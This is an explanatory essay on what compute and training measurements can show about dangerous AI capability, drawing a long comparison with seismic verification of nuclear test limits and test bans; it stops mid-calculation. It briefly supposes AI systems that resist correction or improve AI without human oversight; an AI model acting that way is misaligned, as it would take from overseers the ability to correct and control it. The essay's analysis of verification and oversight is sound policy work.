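# What verifying compute or training can and cannot show about dangerous AI capability

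## What a verifier measures and what a negotiator wants to know

In arms control, verification means checking that a party is doing what it agreed to do, using evidence it cannot easily falsify. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote such checks into several of their nuclear treaties. Since about 2023, researchers have worked on applying the practice to artificial intelligence (AI), where an agreement might cap the size of data centres, the computation used to develop a new model, or the rate at which developers move on to more capable models. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on the leading AI developers to coordinate a slowdown (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). This is usually called pacing, which means deliberately delaying the date at which anyone develops AI of a given capability.

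Verifiers in both fields measure proxies, quantities that stand in for the ones they care about but cannot measure directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that states would ideally restrict dangerous development itself, perhaps by requiring approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a given system is safe. The field does not yet understand AI safety well enough for that, so the paper uses a limit on computation instead. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state could robustly confirm that a rival's model took fewer than some number of operations to train and still need a separate analysis to find out whether the rule addresses its concerns.

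### From a visible sign to an intended use

The reasoning behind any such agreement goes from a visible sign to a quantity the verifier works out from it, then to a capability, and then to the use someone intends for that capability.

An underground nuclear test shakes the rock, and seismometers far away record the tremor. Seismologists estimate the yield, the energy released in kilotons of TNT equivalent, from the size of the tremor, using a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. An analyst can use the yield to reason about the weapon, though more loosely, since a compact missile warhead and a heavy, unwieldy bomb may release the same energy. The seismogram holds almost no information about whether the owner means to deter an attack or to launch one.

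For AI, the visible signs are chips and power. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list heat that infrared satellites can detect, electricity use, and surges in chip imports. Energy use gives a rough estimate of computation. A site that draws 100 megawatts for 90 days uses about 8 × 10^14 joules, so if its chips perform 3 × 10^11 useful operations per joule, it has done about 2 × 10^26 operations. That estimate doubles if the chips are twice as efficient, and only half of it counts as training if half the power went to answering customers' questions. Wasil and colleagues accept that such coarse estimates may catch only large violations, and note that a determined state could put the building underground or pump its heat into a lake.

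Even if a verifier knows a model's training compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, they must still infer what the model can do, and then what its owner wants it for. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both for defending a network and for breaking into one.

An agreement can limit the same quantity that verifiers measure. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests applied to yield, so enforcing it required only a good estimate of yield. A cap on training compute would work the same way. The parties would still have to decide whether the capped quantity is a close enough proxy for the danger they fear, because that can't be settled by verification.

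Verifiers focus on compute mainly because they can check it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* observes that chips are physical, countable and possible to withhold, and that a single company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones. The brief lists the amount, location and allocation of compute among the things that parties could verify now or soon. It omits a model's inner workings because even developers cannot yet read them reliably. In a passage that Wheatley quotes, Anthropic likewise called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

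### How a language model is made, and where the compute goes

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through an enormous body of text, predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure nudges the weights after each error. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe runs of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The standard estimate of the cost, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also uses, is

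$$C \approx 6NT$$

where *N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *T* the number of tokens. The six is made up of about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. European and American legal thresholds use totals of this kind.

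Pretraining produces a text predictor. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks. Some post-training is further practice on chosen examples, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the procedure rewards good attempts. Compute is harder to account for here than in pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* adds up the compute for three steps: generating several answers to each prompt, scoring those answers' probabilities with a reference model, and updating the weights. Only the update changes the model. Generating answers is the same kind of work as serving customers, and Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count it as part of a company's internal use of its models. This makes it hard for a verifier to tell training from use by what the workload looks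 like.

Using a trained model also takes compute. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so a developer can get better answers with more test-time compute, the computation a finished model uses while working on a task. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and test-time compute, though larger pretraining runs still help.

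Developers divide their compute differently, and few publish the split. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU-hours in one full development pipeline, or 17% of the compute excluding offline data generation. That share will probably grow, because longer reasoning makes each practice answer use more compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models, though it calls the estimate somewhat speculative. The Chinese developer Z.ai spent $183 million on research and development compute and $9 million on running models in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A verifier who measured only the final run of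 a released model would have missed most of that work.

A second candidate for measurement is pretraining loss, a pretrained model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the error on that token is −ln *p*, and the loss is the mean over all tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. The paper also stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

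A model's capability is what it is able to do, and its propensity is what it tends to do. A model may be able to write an attack on a hospital's network but refuse every request for one. Training it to refuse changes its propensity but may leave the capability intact. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the two separately among the things a party might want to verify. Neither training compute nor pretraining loss measures propensity.

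### What the parties want assurance about

A government entering an AI agreement might have any of four worries, and they call for different measurements.

A state may fear that a rival will gain a sudden military advantage. Baker and colleagues note that states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them behind. This fear is about the gap between two parties, which may not change if both train models half as capable as they might have. An advantage also doesn't require a giant model, since small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications.

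Another worry is that a model could help someone cause mass harm, for example by building biological weapons or attacking critical networks. This risk depends on particular abilities and how much they add to what a malicious person could already do. A model's overall strength is at best a rough guide to that. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to build biological weapons. The companies could not settle the question even with full access to their own models.

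Whether people lose control of an AI system depends on what the system can do, what it tends to do, and how closely people supervise it. Two models with identical test scores could differ in whether they resist correction.

The last worry is the speed at which AI improves AI. Kaplan gives this as the reason for pacing, saying developers must avoid a process in which AI builds better AI without human oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much of the research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. The speed is hard to measure even from inside a lab. In November 2026 an independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic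 is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

### Three tests for a proxy

Training compute is a good stand-in for ability only to the extent that models trained with the same amount, say 10^25 operations, have similar abilities. Their abilities can differ partly because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, which passes on much of the stronger model's skill with a fraction of the compute. Ability also depends on the compute available when a model is used. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some models now keep improving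 when they get more compute per task than they ever had in training, so the same finished model is weaker or stronger depending on how much compute its user gives it.

The test of drift is whether the relation between the two quantities shifts over time. Developers need less training compute each year to reach a given level of ability because algorithms become more efficient, whereas a kiloton is the same amount of energy as it was in 1974. If efficiency tripled every year, after two years a training run at a fixed compute limit would match one that had originally needed nine times the limit. Chips also become faster and more plentiful. Baker and colleagues conclude that nobody is likely to be able to hold back a specific capability indefinitely, and that verification can at most provide time to prepare defences.

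A measure can be gamed if a party can change it without changing what it stands for. Gaming differs from ordinary cheating because the instrument may still be reading correctly. A state that wants a smaller tremor must, for the most part, set off a smaller bomb. A developer has more room to change the measure alone. Under a limit on pretraining loss, for example, it could pretrain less and use the freed compute for reinforcement learning. Dean and Larsen, who want companies to publish how they divide their compute, warn that firms could, without explicit deception, shift work to outside computers or classify capability research as something else.

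### False alarms and missed violations

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can raise a false alarm, accusing a party that kept the agreement, or miss a violation, clearing a party that broke it. An invented example shows how these mistakes trade off.

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10^26 operations. Developers carry out 100 large runs in a year, and 10 of them exceed the limit. The verifier estimates each run's compute from power use and is usually right to within a factor of two. If it flags every run whose estimate exceeds the limit, it might catch 8 of the 10 violations and wrongly flag 18 of the 90 compliant runs. Fewer than a third of the 26 flagged runs would be violations, and developers will soon learn to ignore the accusations. If it flags only runs estimated at twice the limit or more, it might wrongly flag just one compliant run but catch only 4 violations.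 The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Missing one violation is much worse if a single run is enough to create the danger than if the danger builds up over many runs.

Better instruments reduce both mistakes. Suppose the verifier now measures compute perfectly and flags exactly the 10 runs over the limit. But the parties feared models that could help someone build a biological weapon. Suppose 12 of the year's 100 models can do so, 7 from runs over the limit and 5 from runs under it. The verifier's flags would then include 3 false alarms and miss 5 of the models the parties feared.

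Baker and colleagues set out steps for a verifier whose findings are ambiguous: a request for clarification, then closer inspection, then a temporary shutdown of the suspect data centres. Those steps can establish whether a run exceeded 10^26 operations. A verifier would never start them for the 5 dangerous models below that threshold, because their developers broke no rule.

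## How seismologists policed the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

In early 1963 American and Soviet leaders both seemed to want a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how often foreign inspectors could investigate suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. Moscow offered at most three visits a year. Washington had started at twenty and, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, came down to seven in February. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reported "a complete impasse" in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*. He suggested that the United States could accept three inspections for the whole country and ask for two or three more limited to the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka. About three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in these remote regions, which held few military secrets.

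The Americans wanted inspections because seismologists could not always tell a nuclear test from an earthquake. In 1958, experts met in Geneva to design a monitoring system. They had records of only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton RAINIER test in Nevada, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty. The only method they agreed on for telling explosions from earthquakes was to check which way the ground first moved. A buried explosion pushes rock outwards on every side, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas an earthquake should make it first move down at some stations. To use this method, an analyst has to see the very start of the signal, which background noise often hides.

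In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year between 100 and 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists had found the true number to be about zero. One of his errors was to assume that 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur worldwide each year. The modern figure is about 7,500. American negotiators based their demands on such estimates. In 1960 they asked to inspect roughly 30% of the events nobody could identify, which they took to be about twenty a year in the Soviet Union.

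The two sides never agreed on the number. In August 1963 they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Better seismology might not have saved the wider ban. Richards and Zavales think the Senate would probably have rejected it even if the negotiators had agreed on a number.

### Telling a test from an earthquake

Seismologists solved most of the identification problem by measuring each event in two ways. A tremor sends body waves through the Earth's interior and surface waves along its outer layers. Analysts measure the body-wave magnitude, *m*<sub>b</sub>, from the waves that arrive first, which shake the ground about once a second. They measure the surface-wave magnitude, *M*<sub>s</sub>, from slower waves that take about 20 seconds per cycle. Both scales are logarithmic, so a rise of one unit means ten times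 as much ground motion.

An earthquake occurs when two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault. The slipping surface is large, so it produces strong long-period waves. A nuclear explosion squeezes the rock around a small cavity almost instantly, which produces mostly short-period waves. If an earthquake and an explosion have the same *m*<sub>b</sub>, the earthquake usually has the larger *M*<sub>s</sub>.

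*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes this comparison as the most robust way to identify shallow events. The comparison is inconclusive for events that fall between the two groups, as some Nevada explosions did. It is also hard to use below about magnitude 4.5, because stations outside the country may not pick up the surface waves. But analysts could dismiss more than 90% of Soviet events without it, because the source was too deep to reach by drilling or in an implausible place for a test.

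In the early 1960s, seismologists found that some explosions produced strong Love waves, which are surface waves that shake the ground from side to side. They had expected almost none, based on theory. After that, they put little weight on a method until it had worked on records of real explosions and earthquakes.

Many of those records exist because the test-ban dispute led the US government to spend more on seismology. Before 1960 it spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology. A panel of government advisers recommended about $18 million a year, which the government provided, and the United States set up some 125 standardised stations, most of them abroad. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the US government had wanted them to in 1963.

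### From magnitude to yield

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. Recognising an explosion was no longer enough, and seismologists now had to estimate its size. They used a relation of the form

$$m = a + b\log_{10} Y$$

where *m* is the body-wave magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons. The fitted coefficient *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton test, and *b* is the amount by which magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold.

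Both coefficients depend on the rock near the bomb and the rock far below it. Hard or waterlogged rock near the bomb passes on much of the energy, while loose, dry sediment absorbs it. American scientists found that a test in such sediment produced a signal one-fourteenth as large as the same test in granite. The rock far below the Nevada Test Site is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs a large share of the energy in body waves that pass through it. The rock under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, in what is now Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and the waves lose much less energy there. This difference mostly affects *a*. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that the right correction between the sites may differ for yields far above or below 150 kilotons, in which case *b* differs too.

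Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote these relations from earlier research:

$$\text{Semipalatinsk:}\quad m = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10} Y$$

$$\text{Nevada:}\quad m = 3.92 + 0.81\log_{10} Y$$

The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so a Soviet test exactly at the limit would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.082. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would calculate (6.082 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.669, which is the logarithm of about 467, so a legal test would appear to have released 467 kilotons, about three times the limit. Conversely, a Soviet test that came out at exactly 150 kilotons on the Nevada formula would really have released about 44.

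Negotiators had come close to writing this error into a treaty. In 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and the Soviet Union accepted the threshold, although the two sides disagreed about other terms. American experts believed that 4.75 corresponded to about 20 kilotons. Later formulas put it at about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 at Semipalatinsk. A limit on magnitude would have been easier to check than a limit on yield, because nobody would have had to convert magnitude to yield, but it would have restricted Soviet tests to a quarter the size of American ones.

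There were early signs that explosions of the same size produced stronger seismic waves at some sites than at others. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of chemical explosive underground in Kirgizia, and the Soviet side reported that the seismic waves were as strong as those from a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter refused to accept this without confirming details. Richards and Zavales calculate that the report was about right. The United States got clear evidence in December 1961 from GNOME, a 3-kiloton test in New Mexico salt, which produced stronger signals than a 5-kiloton test in Nevada.

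### The quarrel over Soviet compliance

By the 1980s US government analysts were subtracting a "bias correction" from Soviet magnitudes before converting them to yields, so the figure of 467 kilotons illustrates the problem and was never an official estimate. The argument was over how large the correction should be. The government kept its own formula secret, but the published relations show how much hung on the choice. For a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons, the Nevada formula gives:

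| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|
| None | 467 |
| 0.20 | 264 |
| 0.30 | 199 |
| 0.35 | 173 |
| 0.40 | 150 |

A disagreement of 0.1 changes the estimate by about a third, which is enough to turn a legal test into an apparent violation.

Seismologists estimated the correction by comparing body waves with surface waves, which mostly bypass the hot zone under Nevada. The comparison showed a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units between the two sites. Panels of seismologists repeatedly advised the government to use a larger correction, and the government raised it several times over about a decade.

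Even so, in March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Some Soviet tests had registered markedly higher magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. The largest explosions at Semipalatinsk had also grown about two years after the signing, which would have put them over the limit if the Soviet Union had already been testing right up to it. But there were innocent explanations for the growth. The site had shown a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and Soviet planners may have moved their larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic.

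The Office of Technology Assessment found the charge of Soviet cheating unconvincing. With a correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, but so did about as many American tests when analysts applied the same method to them. With a correction of 0.35, the six largest Soviet tests at the site between 1976 and 1986 averaged almost exactly 150 kilotons. Statisticians at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with the treaty. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) concluded that the claims of cheating were incorrect and resulted from analysts' failure to allow properly for geology.

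The critics had the stronger argument, but nearly all of their evidence for the correction was indirect. They had used seismic waves and other signs of hot rock under the western United States to infer how well Soviet rock carries the waves. No American had measured the yield of a Soviet test at the site.

### What a factor of two means

Seismologists state the precision of a yield estimate as a factor of uncertainty. With a factor of 2, the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate in 95% of cases. For an estimate of 150 kilotons, the range is 75 to 300 kilotons. The Department of Defense gave the Senate these figures in early 1987 in a way that suggested the Soviet Union could set off a 300-kiloton explosion and appear to comply.

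The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading. The chance that a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 kilotons or less is under 1 in 40. The chance that two such tests would both be measured that low is about 1 in 1,600, and for three it is about 1 in 64,000. A state that cheats cannot know in advance whether random error will make its test look smaller or larger, and each further test makes exposure more likely.

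That reasoning applies only to random error. If American analysts had been subtracting too large a correction, they would have underestimated every Soviet test, and a Soviet government that knew this could have exploited it each time. Averaging over more seismometers does not remove an error that affects all of them. This is why the Office of Technology Assessment considered calibrating the test sites the most important single step towards better yield estimates.

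Random error is more of a problem for a state that keeps the treaty. If the Soviet Union had carried out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, an observer with an uncertainty factor of 2 would have had a 92% chance of measuring at least one of them at 225 kilotons or more. The Office of Technology Assessment compared enforcing the treaty to enforcing a speed limit, where police ignore drivers slightly over it, and suggested that a measurement of 180 to 190 kilotons would indicate a likely violation. But with a factor of 2, about 28% of tests at exactly 150 kilotons would measure above 185. With a factor of 1.3, about 6% would, which is still enough to make a false alarm likely over 20 tests. The office sensibly advised judging compliance by the whole pattern of testing.

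Washington also changed its standard for adequate precision. In 1974 it accepted an uncertainty of a factor of 2 at 90% confidence, or about 2.5 at the 95% level used later. By 1987 it wanted a factor of 1.3. Many people suspected the administration had picked that figure because its preferred on-site instrument could achieve it.

### Measuring a Soviet test on site

The instrument, CORRTEX, is an electrical cable that engineers lower into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes and short-circuits more of the cable, and equipment at the surface records how quickly the intact length shrinks. Engineers use this rate to work out how fast the shock wave is expanding, then calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

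CORRTEX avoids the thousands of kilometres of rock that complicate a distant seismic reading, but near the treaty limit, an error of one metre in the distance between cable and bomb changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. It also requires the host country to admit foreign staff and their equipment. The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX on every test above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a few calibration shots would be enough, because seismologists could then estimate later yields about as well from a distance.

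The 1974 treaty provided for a weak form of calibration. Once it was in force, each side would give the other geological data and the yields of two explosions from each distinct testing area. But the United States held back from ratifying it, at least partly because it doubted that it could measure Soviet tests well enough, so it never received the data that would have helped it measure them. Those data would have had limited value anyway, because the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other declared.

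In July 1987 Soviet negotiators proposed that each country measure a test at the other's site, using both CORRTEX and seismometers. Scientists visited the two sites in January 1988 to prepare. The Soviet test in this Joint Verification Experiment took place at Semipalatinsk on 14 September 1988. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom estimated its yield at 113 kilotons by combining body-wave and surface-wave magnitudes, using curves that seismologists had worked out before the experiment. The on-site measurements were very close to that.

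This was a fair test of the old seismic method, because the curves did not depend on the result. A single explosion could still have matched by luck, and Sykes and Ekstrom gave their estimate an uncertainty factor of 1.28 at 68% confidence, or about 1.6 at 95%. Stronger support came in 1989, when Soviet scientists published yields for some of their past tests. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* reports that adding these yields barely changed the relation that outsiders had already derived. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) found that a revised formula for Semipalatinsk also fitted yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s.

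The Office of Technology Assessment had published its study in May 1988, before the experiment, so its figure for a calibrated Soviet site was a forecast. The office based it on what seismologists could already do in Nevada.

| Method | Factor of uncertainty (95%) | Range for an estimate of 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic, as the US government usually described it | 2 | 75–300 |
| Several kinds of seismic wave combined, site not calibrated | 1.5–1.6 | 100–225 at a factor of 1.5 |
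| The same, site calibrated | 1.3 | 115–195 |
| CORRTEX, on site | 1.3 | 115–195 |

Much of the improvement before calibration comes from combining waves that take different routes, because their random errors are largely independent. The further improvement from about 1.5 to 1.3 depends on knowing the site. A calibration holds only where the rock is similar, and rock can vary even within one test site. Ringdal (1989) used yields published by Soviet scientists to compare two explosions in different parts of the same Soviet testing area. After accounting for yield, their body-wave magnitudes differed by 0.13 units, equivalent to an error of about 50% in yield.

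Van der Vink and Paine report that the US Senate unanimously consented to ratification on 25 September 1990, after negotiators had completed extensive new verification protocols. This was sixteen years after the treaty was signed and thirty-three years after the RAINIER test. Seismologists could police the limit because a tremor's size depends on the explosion's energy and the surrounding rock, which stays much the same from one test to the next, and because nobody had a credible way to muffle a test anywhere near 150 kilotons. Since the rock changed so little, calibration could improve estimates of earlier tests as well as later ones. Seismologists outside the Soviet Union had got the correction for Soviet rock nearly right, but confirming it required a measurement at Semipalatinsk, which the Soviet government could have refused to allow.

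## What a verified test ban left unknown about nuclear weapons

In 1983, nine years after signing the treaty that limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the United States began to deploy the B83, a bomb with a maximum yield of about 1.2 megatons, eight times the limit. This was legal because the treaty applied only to test explosions. Designers can test a large weapon at reduced yield and calculate how it would perform at full yield. The treaty also did not limit how many warheads either side built. By Western estimates, the Soviet stockpile more than doubled between 1974 and 1986, to about 40,000.

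Yield describes a single explosion, but the governments that negotiated limits on it worried about the size of the other side's arsenal, the new weapons it was designing, and how it intended to use them. They addressed arsenal size in separate treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the two countries reported their deployed weapons to each other and checked the reports with satellites and, later, on-site inspections. Nobody had an instrument that could detect designs or intentions.

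### Bombs that nobody tested

The United States used a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the design. The bomb fired one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, like a gun, so that together they could sustain an explosive chain reaction. The designers were confident it would work. They were less sure of their plutonium bomb, in which explosives had to squeeze a metal sphere evenly from all sides, so they tested that one in New Mexico three weeks before Hiroshima.

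South Africa later built six gun-type bombs and tested none of them. In 1977 Soviet and American satellites spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert. South Africa abandoned the site under diplomatic pressure but went on to build the bombs. The world got confirmation only in 1993, when President de Klerk announced that his country had made nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Seismic monitoring would not have revealed the program, because there were no test explosions to detect.

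Such bombs are crude and heavy, but they are the kind a government fears a neighbour will build first. Baker explains that the hardest step is obtaining suitable uranium or plutonium, and that designing and assembling a bomb is relatively simple. This is why international inspectors concentrate on accounting for those materials. A country's stock of enriched uranium is a much better guide than its test record to whether it could build a first bomb.

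### Explosions for peaceful purposes

In May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion, which was a recognised category at the time. The United States had studied using nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours, and Soviet engineers eventually used more than 100 of them for purposes such as sealing burning gas wells and hollowing out storage caverns. But a device that can hollow out a cavern can also destroy a city, and it shakes the ground in the same way whatever its owner intends. A more accurate yield estimate would therefore not have shown whether India's device was meant as a weapon. Raja Ramanna, who had led the Indian work, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

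The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 left peaceful explosions to a separate agreement. If that agreement had allowed bigger blasts, either side could have tested a 500-kiloton warhead and claimed it was for digging a canal. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 therefore applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each explosion. A group of explosions could exceed that limit in total if observers could confirm the yield of each one. Explosions at declared weapons test sites fell under the 1974 treaty, and explosions anywhere else fell under the new one.

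The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went further and banned nuclear explosions for any purpose. Verifiers no longer had to judge what an explosion was for, but they had to look for explosions of any size.

### Keeping an arsenal without explosions

The 1996 test ban treaty is not yet in force, though the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have all declared moratoria on testing. Even in force, it would permit much weapons work. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) lists computer modelling, laboratory fusion experiments and subcritical experiments among the permitted activities. In a subcritical experiment, scientists compress plutonium with chemical explosives, without creating a self-sustaining chain reaction, and observe how the metal behaves. The United States carried out 19 of these between 1997 and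 late 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

American laboratories combined such experiments with X-ray machines, supercomputers and the records of more than a thousand past tests. A 2012 National Research Council report judged that the laboratories could maintain the stockpile without explosions better than its 2002 predecessor had predicted. France designed a replacement warhead around a concept it had validated in its last tests, in 1995. It chose a robust design because it could not test the finished warhead.

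China's last acknowledged test was in 1996. The 2012 study, relying on Pentagon figures, estimated that China had 50 to 75 intercontinental missiles. *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026) contains a speech in which DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that China was on track to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Missiles and warheads are different units, but the growth is clearly large. Most of the speech was about numbers and types of weapons: Chinese missile silos, Russian short-range weapons, and a US–Russian treaty on deployed warheads that had expired the day before. Two paragraphs were about testing. Even a perfectly verified test ban would not have limited most of what DiNanno complained about.

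### How a cavity muffles a blast

In February 2026, the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, had 307 certified monitoring facilities out of a planned 337 (Floyd 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). These facilities record seismic waves, sound in the oceans, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive material. The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

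A state can try to hide a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground chamber, a method seismologists call decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, the bomb is packed against the rock, and much of its energy melts and crushes that rock. In a large enough chamber, most of the energy raises the gas pressure instead, and the walls flex and spring back without breaking. The ground still shakes, but only as much as it would from a much smaller explosion. The chamber's volume must increase in proportion to the bomb's yield. Fully decoupling a 5-kiloton explosion in salt about 900 metres down would take a spherical chamber about 73 metres across.

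There is little evidence on how well an underground cavity muffles a nuclear explosion. In 1966 the United States set off a 380-ton nuclear explosion in a Mississippi salt cavity left by an earlier one, and the seismic signal was about 70 times smaller than it would have been without the cavity. In 1976 the Soviet Union set off an explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons at Azgir, in Kazakhstan, in a cavity too small to muffle it fully. Computer models adjusted to fit the American result put the reduction at a factor of 50 to 65, but the National Research Council gives the observed figure as 12 to 15, and stations as far away as Canada recorded the blast. Nobody is known to have tried a nuclear explosion in a hard-rock cavity, where the council assumes a factor of 20 to 40.

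On that assumption, the council estimated what seismic networks could detect in 2010. Its estimates for distant stations apply to Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America.

| Stations | Chance of detection | Ordinary test (tons) | Test in a hard-rock cavity (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within about 1,600 km | 90% | 20 | 400–900 |
| Within about 1,600 km | 10% | 6 | 100–200 |
| Farther away | 90% | 90 | 1,700–3,600 |
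| Farther away | 10% | 40 | 700–1,400 |

A government afraid of exposure would plan around the 10% rows and would have to account for nearby stations. As under the 150-kiloton limit, each further test would add to the risk. The government would also have to hide the digging of the chamber from satellites and keep radioactive gas from leaking through cracks in the rock. The council concluded that an evader would have to stay below 1 kiloton to keep the risk of detection in these regions down to 10%.

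### Why zero is harder to verify than 150 kilotons

When seismologists argued over Soviet tests near 150 kilotons, both sides knew that a nuclear explosion had taken place. Under a total ban, the dispute is often over whether one took place at all.

The 1996 treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. Governments had discussed allowing very small ones, with proposed limits ranging from a few pounds to several hundred tons of TNT equivalent, but settled on allowing none. An advisory group of the CTBTO (2019) stressed that all signatories share this "zero-yield" understanding. The ban therefore covers explosions far too small for distant instruments to detect.

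Hydronuclear tests, in which a chain reaction starts but releases very little energy, are just above the line. The United States has used the term for yields below 2 kilograms of TNT, one 75-millionth of the old limit, and Russia for yields up to 100 kilograms. American laboratories carried out 46 such tests during a moratorium from 1958 to 1961, mostly to find out whether a warhead could produce a nuclear explosion in an accident. The largest released less energy than five grams of TNT. President Eisenhower ruled that they were not weapon tests. Soviet and Russian scientists carried out about 90 up to 1990. A former Russian minister of atomic energy likewise classed anything under a ton as a laboratory experiment.

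A hydronuclear test inside a strong steel vessel may give distant monitors nothing to record. According to the National Research Council, even inspectors stationed nearby might struggle to tell it from a permitted subcritical experiment. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) note in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* that the United States has accused Russia of conducting prohibited tests. The council judged in 2012 that without access to Russia's Arctic test site, no physical measurement could settle what Russia was doing there.

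### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

In his February 2026 speech DiNanno also accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. He said China had prepared for tests of hundreds of tons, but gave no yield for this one. Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, cited as evidence a magnitude 2.75 event at the Lop Nor test grounds, recorded by a station 720 kilometres away in Kazakhstan. He saw very little possibility that it was anything but a single explosion, according to Al Arabiya English's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

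The National Research Council's formula for small explosions in regions where seismic waves travel well, as they do around Lop Nor, gives a rough idea of the size:

$$2.75 = 4.45 + \log_{10} Y$$

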